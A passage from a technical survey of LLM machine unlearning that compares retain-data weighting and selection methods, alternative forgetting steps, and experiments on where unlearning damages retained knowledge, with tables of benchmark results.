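In these experiments, the method also subtracts a similar term that counts only the unwanted answers. It then converts the scores into weights that average 1, with limits on extreme values. A question about the most famous left-handed baseball player got a weight of 2.66, and one about problems with expansive soil got 0.89. Forget examples also get weights, which are lower for examples that strongly influence the retain data.

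An ablation tests the two kinds of weight separately. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts correct answers to ordinary questions, and the attack rate is the share of triggered questions that still get a science-fiction answer. Lower is better for both.

| Weights used | Perplexity | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (all examples equal) | 45.3 | 0.25 |
| Forget examples only | 46.7 | 0.16 |
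| Retain examples only | 44.4 | 0.24 |
| Both | 44.6 | 0.15 |

Retain weights alone improved perplexity by 0.9 and left the attack rate almost unchanged. Adding them to the forget weights improved perplexity by 2.1, more than undoing the harm the forget weights had caused. Scores for the complete method varied by about 0.2 between random seeds, so these small gains are probably real. The original model scored 50.5, and one retrained on clean data scored 30.6.

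This shows that unequal retain weights can help, but RapidUn doesn't base its weights on how much damage each example suffers. It gives a retain example more weight if it helps other retain examples and less if it influences the forget set. If influence roughly measures how far two gradients point the same way, penalizing influence on the forget set lowers the weight of the examples that gradient ascent damages most. The perplexity test covers general questions, so it couldn't have detected a loss on the forget set's neighbours.

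In a further test, Zhao and colleagues varied how similar the retain examples were to the forget examples. Moving from the least to the most similar raised perplexity from 45.2 to 48.5 with equal weights, but only from 44.4 to 45.1 with RapidUn. Attack rates also rose, from 0.24 to 0.34 with equal weights and from 0.15 to 0.17 with RapidUn. RapidUn's weights evidently limited the interference from similar retain data, but neither measure could detect whether they also lost the protection that such data provides.

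RASLIK, from Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026), selects examples instead of weighting them. It starts from an unwanted output and a large training collection, with no forget or retain set given. It uses random projection to compress each training example's gradient to a short list of numbers, then compares it with the gradient of the unwanted output. The examples whose gradients are closest to it in direction become the forget set, and those closest to the opposite direction become the retain set.

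To isolate the effect of the retain set, Liu and colleagues compared RASLIK with a version that used the same forget set but drew its retain data at random. They tested both in eight settings, covering two models, two datasets and two unlearning methods. RASLIK's own retain set scored better in all eight on a combined measure of distance from perfect forgetting and retention, and they conclude that the choice of retain data matters. RASLIK's set improved forgetting in seven settings but retention in only five. In the setting where retention improved most, word overlap with the correct answers to unrelated questions rose from 0.204 to 0.247. In another setting, it fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

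The gradient calculation above suggests why forgetting improved more reliably. When a retain example's gradient points opposite to the forget gradient, gradient ascent on the forget data tends to lower the loss on that example, so it needs little protection. Ordinary training on the example moves the parameters against its own gradient, which is roughly the direction that raises the forget loss. RASLIK's retain data therefore helps forgetting, and is nearly the opposite of what maximally interfered retrieval would select.

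Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, object that examples unlike the forget set don't necessarily help to preserve a model's abilities. GRACE removes the forget direction from every retain gradient:

$$g_x^{\perp} = g_x - \frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f$$

GRACE removes the component that predicts damage from gradient ascent, clusters the examples by what remains, and picks representatives from each cluster so that common kinds of text don't dominate. In most of the settings tested, this preserved general ability better than RASLIK did, at a similar level of forgetting. Because GRACE selects retain data for variety without accounting for harm, its success is better evidence for broad coverage than for weighting by damage.

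### DRO on the retain set

The most direct evidence against minimax retain weights comes from *BalDRO* (Shao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). *BalDRO* applies DRO to the forget set, where some examples are much harder to unlearn than others. One version trains only on the half of each batch with the highest forget loss. The other weights each example in proportion to exp(ℓ/β), where a smaller β concentrates the weight on the hardest examples. On TOFU with 1% of authors to forget, the two versions raised NPO's forgetting score from 0.77 to 0.92 and 0.99, respectively.

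Shao and colleagues also applied DRO to the retain loss and found that it "brings negligible benefit". On TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, using DRO on the forget set alone gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general ability. They infer that retain examples are naturally balanced.

This may well be true for TOFU. Its retain set consists of questions about other invented authors, all written to the same pattern, so no group may be much more vulnerable than the rest. Chang and Lee's TOFU scores fit this, since NPO damaged sentence-form neighbours and questions about other authors equally. The inference is harder to make for MUSE, because its forget and retain texts overlap heavily in meaning, and some passages could be far more exposed than others.

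The experiment couldn't have detected a benefit to such passages, though. Shao and colleagues measured performance on retained data by averages, using TOFU's overall utility score and MUSE's score for knowledge of the retained texts. In the two-parameter example, minimax weights reduce the damage to the neighbours but make the average worse, so a supporter of minimax weighting should expect the average not to improve. Their DRO also picked out single high-loss examples rather than groups of neighbours. With an answer-fitting loss, many of those examples may have high loss only because their answers are hard to predict.

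Other researchers have started to measure retained groups separately. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* reports how accuracy changes for each remaining demographic group after an image model forgets one of them, and counts a change of more than 2% as meaningful. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) criticises earlier work for averaging over the whole retain set, and handles the retain examples most closely tied to the forget set separately. A fairer test of minimax retain weights would use SUITE's tiers as the groups and compare accuracy on the worst tier at the same level of forgetting.

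## The case for changing the forgetting step instead

The four answers so far leave the forgetting update unchanged and use retain data to limit the damage it does. A developer can also change the update so that it does less damage.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that when a model unlearned that the capital of France is Paris, it also unlearned Italy's capital about 75% as strongly, perhaps because it had partly unlearned the word "capital". The paper argues that it is better to avoid such damage than to train on a retain set afterward, which takes a lot of compute and doesn't undo all of it.

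### Damage that remains after training on every retained example

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked out where the damage falls in two simple kinds of model. They measured damage against a model retrained without the forget set.

In linear regression, the prediction for an input x is the inner product θ·x. The gradient of the squared error on a forgotten point x_f lies along x_f, so every step of gradient ascent moves θ in that direction. The prediction for a retained point x_q then shifts in proportion to x_q·x_f, and its expected squared error rises with the square of that number:

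$$\text{loss after gradient ascent} - \text{loss after retraining} \;\approx\; c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. The factor c depends on x_f and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q. If all inputs have length one, the damage at a point whose inner product with x_f is 0.9 is nine times the damage at a point where it is 0.3, and there is almost no damage at a point at right angles to x_f.

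That result involves no retain data. Dolgova and Stich add it and study a logistic regression model, which converts the logit θ·x into the probability of a "yes". The model is overparameterised, meaning it has at least as many parameters as training examples and can fit them all exactly. To make the model forget, they train it on a fresh random label for each forgotten example at every step, which on average pushes the logit to 0, or a probability of 50%. They also train it on every retained example. They prove that, if training runs to convergence with very slight weight decay, the model agrees with the retrained model on all the retained examples. The two models can still disagree on new inputs.

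Unlearning and retraining can give different parameters, even in a model with only two. Suppose the only retained example is (1, 0), with a correct logit of 2, and the forgotten example is (0.6, 0.8). Retraining on the retained example gives θ = (2, 0), the smallest parameters that fit it. Unlearning has to give a logit of 2 on the retained example and 0 on the forgotten one, and only θ = (2, −1.5) does both.

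| Input | Logit after retraining | Logit after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retained example (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forgotten example (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| New input (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The new input's probability of a "yes" falls from 83% to 67%. The retain loss is already as low as it can go, so giving the retained example more weight would change nothing. In general, the error on a new input depends on how much of that input lies in the forgotten directions. Here the new input equals 0.35 times the retained example plus 0.75 times the forgotten one, and the error is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

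The theorem shows that a perfect score on the retain set doesn't prove that nearby inputs are safe. Neighbours can still be useful as retain data, because in a model with more parameters, a retained example very close to the new input would determine the prediction there.

### A better target for the forgotten examples

In the same example, the retrained model gives the forgotten input a logit of 1.2, because that input partly resembles the retained one. If unlearning had used 1.2 as the target instead of 0, it would have reached θ = (2, 0) and damaged nothing. A developer can't know this target without retraining, so Dolgova and Stich estimate it with a small "local teacher", a network trained only on retained examples near the forget set.

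They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by deleting half of the training pictures of couches. The method has five steps:

1. Run the original network on all the images, and average its internal representations of the forgotten couches.
2. Select the 1,000 retained images whose representations are most similar to that average.
3. Train a small network on those images with their correct labels.
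4. Record the small network's class probabilities for each forgotten couch, keeping the top three.
5. Fine-tune the original network on those probabilities for the forgotten couches and on the correct labels for all the retained images.

The table gives percentage accuracy on couches and two average gaps from the retrained model, in points. The overall gap covers accuracy on all forgotten, retained and test images, plus the result of a privacy attack. The couch gap covers the three couch columns. Influence unlearning directly estimates how removing the examples would change the parameters.

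| Method | Forgotten couches | Retained couches | New couches | Overall gap | Couch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 24.3 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |

Influence unlearning came second overall, but it misclassified a quarter of the couches it was supposed to keep. The local teacher was less than five points from retraining on couches, and no other method came within 12.

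The column for new couches is less favourable to the local teacher, which fell more than six points short of retraining, while random labels matched retraining almost exactly. This is not a clear win for random labels, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures of couches and random labels also left the network recognising far more of the forgotten ones. But according to the theory, new inputs are where retain training fails, and they are also where the experiment supports the local teacher least.

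Deleting 90% of the couches was harder for every method. The local teacher kept 75.6% accuracy on the remaining couches, compared with 98.8% for retraining. Influence unlearning kept only 17.6%, although its overall gap was 2.9 points.

### Less weight for forget examples that conflict with retain data

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, keep the usual forgetting methods and change how much each forget example counts. Each forget example i gets a score $a_i$ and then a weight $\omega_i$:

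$$a_i = \bar g_r\cdot g_i, \qquad \omega_i = n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the prediction loss on example i, $\bar g_r$ is the average gradient over the retain set, and $n_f$ is the number of forget examples. Both gradients come from the original model. A step of gradient ascent on example i raises the average retain loss roughly in proportion to $a_i$, so the examples that would raise it most get the least weight. The weights average 1, and a smaller τ makes them more unequal. With τ = 0.03, the value Niu and colleagues use, two examples with scores of 0.01 and 0.04 would get weights of 1.46 and 0.54.

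GUARD was tested on TOFU with a Llama 2 model that had to forget 10% of the benchmark's invented authors. The table shows word overlap with the correct answers, and the points lost on retained questions for every 100 points lost on forgotten ones.

| Method | Retained questions | Forgotten questions | Retained loss per 100 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 98.5 | – |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 | 31.7 |
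| RMU | 84.5 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| NPO with GUARD, scores from the full retain set | 89.3 | 33.8 | 14.3 |
| NPO with GUARD, scores from 20% of the retain set | 87.2 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| NPO with GUARD, scores from questions written by GPT-4 | 86.1 | 34.9 | 19.6 |

GUARD halved the damage from NPO at about the same level of forgetting, and it kept most of that gain when its scores were computed from a fifth of the retain set. The unlearning still ran on the full data, so the result shows that a developer can estimate the weights from a small sample, not that they can unlearn with little retain data. GUARD also couldn't prevent severe damage from plain gradient ascent. It raised overlap on retained questions from 0.2 to 22.4, still far below the original 98.6.

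GUARD depends on differences in how much the forget examples conflict with the retain data. Niu and colleagues prove that, for a single small step, its advantage over gradient ascent is proportional to the variance of the scores. If every forget example conflicts equally, all the weights are 1 and GUARD has no effect.

A more serious problem is that $\bar g_r$ is an average, so it can hide effects on neighbours just as average accuracy does. Suppose neighbours make up 2% of the retain set. Forget example A's gradient has an inner product of 5 with the neighbours' mean gradient and 0 with the mean gradient of the rest, so its score is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. For example B, the inner products are 0 and 0.2, so its score is 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196. GUARD would give more weight to A because its score is lower, even though A does all the harm to the neighbours. A developer could avoid this by scoring each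 forget example separately against each group of retain data and using the highest score. TOFU's retain set is uniform, so it can't be used to test whether this matters in practice.

### Forgetting fewer examples and fewer words

Another option is to leave out some of the forget set. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) compared forget sets on different topics and found that models kept less of their general ability when their internal representations of the forget examples were more spread out (correlation −0.714). UPCORE therefore drops the 10% of forget examples that are the biggest outliers, which it finds by repeatedly splitting the representations at random and picking those isolated after the fewest splits.

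Patil and colleagues ran gradient ascent on a Llama 3.1 model with topics from Counterfact, a collection of short factual prompts. The original model's word-overlap score on neighbours was 0.820. After unlearning, it was 0.144 with the full forget set, 0.104 with examples dropped at random, and 0.190 with UPCORE, which prunes outliers. UPCORE helped, but the model still lost more than three-quarters of its score.

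The model also forgot most of the pruned examples, because forgetting spread from the examples that remained. The score on the pruned examples fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, but only to 0.231 with NPO. Relying on this spread may be acceptable when the aim is to remove a topic, but it would be a poor way to handle a legal request to delete particular records.

Patil and colleagues also checked whether topics whose gradients resembled those of MMLU questions caused larger drops in MMLU accuracy, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.020). This result and GUARD's can both be right, because Patil and colleagues compared whole topics, whereas GUARD compares examples within one forget set and also accounts for gradient size. Still, GUARD's score may predict damage less reliably than the mathematics of a single step suggests.

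Unlearning methods can also select single tokens to forget. A sentence containing a private address also contains ordinary pronouns and prepositions, and lowering their probability harms the model for no benefit. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, unlearn only the tokens that carry the unwanted information. They report that this preserved more of the model's ability with six unlearning methods on two benchmarks, but it requires two assistant models to choose the tokens during training. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight each token by the entropy of the model's own prediction, so they need no outside model. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, and it tends to be higher for informative words than for words that only hold a sentence together. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the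 token weights during unlearning, using conflict with the retain data to decide which tokens to spare.

Choosing tokens wouldn't have helped with the capital of France. "Paris" is the informative word there, and reducing its probability is what damaged "Rome".

### Choosing where forgotten text ends up

RMU's random target produces activations that the network's later layers have never processed, which may explain the gibberish that followed a mention of biosecurity. Ling and colleagues designed RA² to move the activations to values those layers can already process.

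RA² first runs the model on retain text and stores 5,000 varied activations from one layer as "anchors". For each token of forget text, it finds the few nearest anchors (three, in the main experiments) and trains the model to turn the token's activation, u, towards them:

$$L_{\text{attract}} = \sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(u, r_j)\big)$$

The sum runs over the nearest anchors $r_j$, and the weights $\alpha_j$ are larger for closer ones. A second term penalises changes to a higher layer's activations on retain text. The rest of the network should then process the forgotten text as if it were ordinary text without the hazardous content.

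The retain data was Wikitext and the model was Zephyr-7B. The last column shows results on the mixed test, which puts a WMDP question before each MMLU question. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 56.4 | 29.4 |
| RA² | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| RA², pushing away from the anchors | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |
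| RA², weaker retain term | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| RA², no retain term | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |

The hazardous question lowered the original model's score by only about two points, so distraction explains very little of the drop after unlearning. Mixed-test averages over ten runs were close to these figures, at 29.5% for RMU and 42.2% for RA².

The version that pushes activations away from the anchors is the best evidence in this section for changing the forgetting step. It used the same retain data and retain loss as RA², forgot roughly as much, and scored slightly higher on plain MMLU. On the mixed test, however, it fell to chance, 19 points below RA². That difference must therefore come from the direction in which forgetting moved the activations.

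The evidence for using anchors as the destination is weaker. Ling and colleagues also tuned NPO, which has no anchors, to a similar level of forgetting. It scored 45.3% on the mixed test, slightly better than RA² alone, and 54.2% on plain MMLU. Adding RA²'s anchors and retain term together raised NPO's scores to 49.1% and 57.3%.

The mixed test also draws on all of MMLU, so the question after the hazardous one may be about algebra or accounting. A good score means that the model can still answer ordinary questions in a hazardous context, but it is weak evidence that the model still knows introductory virology.

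### The retain data these methods still use

Supporters of retain data can reply that nearly all of these methods depend on it. The local teacher trains on retained neighbours, GUARD takes its weights from the retain gradient, and RA² takes its anchors from retain text. Patil and colleagues train on a retain set alongside the pruned forget set. Even *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* relies on retain examples to avoid damage. Its method changes a parameter only if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign for that parameter, so for small steps, each permitted change also lowers the retain loss.

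RA² depends heavily on this data. Without its retain term, it lost almost all of its MMLU ability. Cutting the term's weight from 260 to 80 lowered the mixed score from 43.0% to 29.3%, the same as RMU's, so the good result needed a strong retain term as well as a good direction.

Which retain data a method uses can matter just as much. When Dolgova and Stich trained the local teacher on 1,000 random images instead of the nearest ones, it recognised almost none of the forgotten couches, since 1,000 random images would include only about five couches. The unlearned network's accuracy then fell to 20.0% on forgotten couches, far below the retrained network's 47.4%, and from 43.0% to 37.6% on new couches. This happened even though the final step still trained on every retained image.

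A supporter of better forgetting steps can answer that a good step needs less retain data. Ling and colleagues reduced RA²'s retain set from 500 Wikitext passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same, and plain MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%. The mixed score rose from 41.8% to 51.8%, though weaker forgetting could account for some of the increase. Needing only 25 passages also makes it easier for a developer to choose them carefully.

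But no teacher, anchor or average gradient can represent a subject that is missing from the retain data. Developers still have to collect neighbours, though these methods can make better use of them.

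## Where the damage falls and which tests detect it

If unlearning mainly damages knowledge close to the forget set, a developer should first collect retain data close to that set, but broad text will protect more if unlearning damages everything a little. The experiments seem to support both views, partly because they measure closeness to the forget set in different ways.

### Damage by distance in topic

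In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and drew ten forget sets from each topic, each containing 50 passages. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after making the forgotten tokens less probable. They then measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other nine topics.

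Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on text about the same topic and 2.42 times on text about other topics. The increases followed the same order in all six combinations of model and method.

The gradient ascent runs had no retain loss. Su and colleagues cite this to explain why gradient ascent did more harm than NPO and UNDIAL, but they don't say what retain term those two methods used. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%, so they may have done less damage elsewhere partly because they forgot less.

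Because higher perplexity doesn't always mean wrong answers, Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and gave them to the Llama models that had undergone gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics.

By this measure, distance hardly mattered outside the forget set. If 2% of users' questions concern the forgotten topic and 98% concern other topics, new errors on the forgotten topic lower overall accuracy by 0.07 points, and new errors on other topics lower it by 2.8 points. Without a retain loss, nearly all the new wrong answers would be to questions unrelated to the forget set.

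### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. For each pair of a forget set f and an evaluation set e, they defined a damage ratio:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

PPL is perplexity. A ratio of 0 means unlearning did no harm on the evaluation set, and a ratio of 1 means it did as much harm there as on the forget set. The average results for Llama with gradient ascent correspond to ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

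The predictor uses 80 features and needs no gradients or unlearned models. Some features describe only the forget set or only the evaluation set, such as the length of its passages or how much they resemble each other. Others compare the two sets. A small separate model turns each passage into a vector, and the distance between the two sets' average vectors was the strongest predictor. Larger distances predicted less damage to the evaluation set. Longer forget passages predicted more damage, while features of the evaluation set alone mattered less.

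To test the predictor on unseen topics, Su and colleagues left out each of nine topics in turn and kept a tenth for a final test. They tried three kinds of regression. The table gives R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictor explained, for whichever regression did best on the nine topics.

| Model and unlearning method | Nine topics, each left out in turn | Tenth topic, same regression |
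|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Picking the best regression after seeing the tenth topic's results would raise that column to between 0.58 and 0.89, but a developer couldn't know in advance which one to pick. The test is also small, with only one extra topic.

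Su and colleagues suggest using the predictor to rank evaluation sets by risk, then adding retain data where the risk is highest. Their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. They report a rank correlation of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, but a control experiment on Llama, described as following the same procedure, gives 0.541. The distance between the average vectors alone gave 0.426. The predictor looks useful for choosing which subjects to check first, but not for deciding which to skip.

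### Searching for failures

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested RMU on hazardous biology, and three other methods on harmful requests about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

To find failures near the forget set, they extracted keywords from each forget example and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a forget example explained how to mix the ingredients of a bomb, a nearby question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. They generated these questions without looking at the unlearned models' answers.

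To look for damage further from the forget set, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model gave the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish, and extra rewards encouraged variety. They kept only questions that had received the highest reward, then removed invalid questions, questions answerable from the forget set, and near-duplicates.

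The judge scored answers from 1 to 10. The table compares the results with scores on MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended tasks scored on the same scale.

| Method | Mean score near the forget set | Nearby questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a matching loss | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.5 |
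| NPO with an answer-fitting loss | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.3 → 7.0 |

The 98.7% figure means that 74 of RMU's 75 searched questions received the lowest score. The search selected those questions because they produced gibberish, so a failure rate near 100% is expected. The figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such a failure. RMU's searched questions also may not have been far from the forget set, since Ko and colleagues found them similar in meaning to the nearby questions.

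The nearby questions are better evidence because nobody selected them for failure. Their scores fell by 3.4 to 5.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.6 points on MT-Bench. Both tests require open-ended answers, so the answer format can't explain the whole difference.

### Questions at the boundary of the hazardous topic

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions even closer to the forgotten knowledge. GPT-5.2 sorted WMDP's hazardous questions into 25 biology and 25 computer security categories, then wrote four safe, expert-level questions for each. A human expert checked the security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

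The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, in percent. ELM trains a model to avoid tokens that suggest expertise in the forgotten subject.

| Model, method and field | All MMLU subjects | Related MMLU subjects | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 58.7 → 57.6 | 72.0 → 69.2 | 98 → 47 |
| Zephyr, RMU, security | 58.7 → 57.6 | 56.5 → 52.0 | 96 → 46 |
| Llama, ELM, biology | 60.1 → 53.9 | 74.7 → 66.3 | 100 → 48 |
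| Llama, ELM, security | 60.1 → 53.9 | 55.5 → 51.5 | 97 → 38 |
| Llama, NPO, security | 60.1 → 49.0 | 55.5 → 42.5 | 97 → 77 |

With 100 questions per field, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so drops of 50 points are far too large to be due to chance. Most of this damage did not show up even on MMLU's high school and college questions in the same field. NPO on Llama was an exception, with a 20-point drop at the boundary and an 11-point drop on MMLU as a whole.

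The boundary questions match the hazardous questions in both subject matter and technical style, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to match both. The drops therefore can't show whether the subject matter or the style caused the damage.

Some of the lost answers were also recoverable. Zephyr with ELM answered 28% of the biology boundary questions correctly, but 93% when solved examples from the boundary set preceded the questions, so it evidently still had most of the knowledge. The same kind of examples lowered the accuracy of Zephyr with RMU from 47% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

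Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured damage across the whole range from the hazardous topic to unrelated ones. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each, and generated about 353,000 questions from the articles. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3 did the most damage near the target and still did some far away. After ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. The accuracy curves for ELM and RMU hardly changed on other base models, so the spread of damage seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model.

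However, their distance measure reflects more than meaning. The articles closest to "Agent Orange" include an album of that name and a food dye called Citrus Red 2.

### Damage that follows form, language or the rest of the prompt

Rinberg and colleagues also found that models lost far more accuracy on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. They infer that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings more than it removes concepts. Alternatively, the WMDP questions may cover hazardous details that Wikipedia mostly leaves out, in which case a large gap would be the desired result.

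*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests form more directly, in models that take both images and text. It builds harmless tasks around general patterns found in the forget set's harmful answers, such as step-by-step solutions or phrases like "fill A with B". After RMU with a retain set of school science questions, the quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to these tasks fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, while its score on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, rose from 23.8 to 25.3. The study has no matching set of harmless tasks with unrelated patterns, so some of the drop may reflect damage to long answers in general.

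Chang and Lee still provide the best-controlled evidence that sentence form matters. They separated form from topic and found the largest losses on questions that share the forget set's sentence form. Benchmarks like theirs may exaggerate the effect because users' questions are much more varied. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that TOFU's questions and answers follow rigid templates.

Damage can also depend on language. In its 2026 experiments, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that retained knowledge sometimes degraded on questions in the language used for unlearning but changed little on questions in other languages. An English-only retain test could therefore miss damage from unlearning a German forget set.

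A question may even fail only because of what stands beside it. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one forget question and one retain question from TOFU in the same prompt, in both orders. They averaged the answer scores over the two orders and calculated

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{retain score} - \text{forget score},\, 0)$$

A model scores 1 if it answers every retain question and no forget question. It scores 0 if it treats the two kinds of question alike, whether by answering everything or by refusing everything.

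Ten existing methods scored poorly on SEPS, the best of them reaching 0.28. One method, which makes the model's predictions on forget questions as uncertain as possible, scored 0.04 on SEPS, although it scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for retained ability when each question was asked alone.

Models unlearned with methods that don't prescribe a response to forget questions tended to fail a retain question when the prompt also contained a forget question. Models trained to refuse forget questions tended to answer whichever question came first and refuse the next. When a prompt contained two retain questions, these refusal-trained models did worse on the second than on a forget question asked alone.

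Ling and colleagues found a similar collapse when a hazardous question preceded an ordinary MMLU question. In these cases, the model can fail even a retain question on a topic far from the forget set.

As a remedy, Jeung and colleagues trained the model on prompts that mixed forget and retain questions. This raised the SEPS score to 0.55 when the target response to forget questions was a refusal. The model also separated the two kinds of question in prompts with up to eight questions, more than any training prompt contained.

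### Closeness inside the network

Similarity in topic and similarity in form could cause damage for the same reason if both make the network process two inputs in similar ways. That would fit Dolgova and Stich's result that damage grows with the square of the inner product between two inputs. It would also fit *GONE* (2026), which found that changes to retained facts closely tracked how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts. Xu and colleagues report more damage to retained examples whose activations are closer to the forget set's.

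An image experiment by Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, seems to contradict this. They removed 5,000 random training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier and kept 35,000. For each forgotten image, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar internal representation, giving them a test set of 4,575 images.

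The baseline method reset the parameters that mattered most to the forgotten images, then retrained them on the retained images. Compared with a network retrained from scratch, it lost 0.31 points of accuracy on the images most similar to the forgotten ones and 0.49 points on all retained images. Accuracy therefore fell slightly less on the most similar images than on average, although the paper's discussion mistakenly gives 0.49 as the loss for the most similar images.

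Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the most similar images are typical of their class, so the network can easily relearn them from other images, while unusual images have to be memorised. This explanation is plausible for a forget set drawn at random from every class. It is less relevant when a whole topic is removed, because few examples remain from which to relearn it.

### Why the studies disagree

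Each study can detect only the kinds of closeness that its test varies.

| Study | What the test varied | Where damage was greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Topic, in Wikipedia prose throughout | Same topic, with slightly less on others |
| Chang and Lee | Topic and sentence form separately | Same sentence form |
| Diamant and colleagues | Topic and technical style together | Boundary questions, by a wide margin |
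| You and colleagues | Response pattern, on harmless topics | Tasks with the forget set's patterns |
| Jeung and colleagues | The other question in the prompt | Prompts containing a forget question |
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | Similarity of images within a class | Less similar images, by a small margin |

Su and colleagues used passages of one general style, so they had little chance of finding a strong effect of form. Their topics were also broad, with 202 to 3,276 passages each, so a passage on the "same topic" could be much further from the forget set than Diamant and colleagues' boundary questions were from the hazardous ones.

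The retain data probably explains much of the difference in distant damage. Su and colleagues used gradient ascent with no retain loss, and accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the same one. Diamant and colleagues tested a Zephyr model that was trained with Wikitext as retain data, and it lost one point on MMLU and 51 at the boundary. General text may have protected the distant subjects but not the boundary, which would make the damage look much more local than it would have without that text. The two studies also used different forgetting methods and forget sets, so this comparison can't settle the matter without an experiment that varies the retain data and keeps the forgetting method, the level of forgetting and the test questions the same.

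These findings strengthen the case for including some general retain data, because damage spreads beyond the topic. They also suggest that general data alone is not enough. The boundary results support using neighbours as well, but neighbours chosen only by topic would miss failures caused by form or by the rest of the prompt.

Weights based on intended use would reflect the large share of questions on distant topics, and real logs would supply natural wording and mixed prompts. But a boundary subject that users seldom ask about would still get little protection. Weighting by damage would protect such a subject if the developer knew where the damage falls, which Su and colleagues' predictor can help somewhat to identify. Rinberg and colleagues' curves differ by method and stay similar across models, which strengthens the case for changing the forgetting step.

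### Tests that share the retain set's blind spots

Suppose a developer uses a rule R to find neighbours, such as "other people in the same profession". The rule supplies both the retain set and the test set. If D(x) is the damage to input x, the average damage over all the neighbours that matter is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = P(R)\,\mathbb{E}[D\mid R] + \big(1-P(R)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[D\mid \text{not } R]$$

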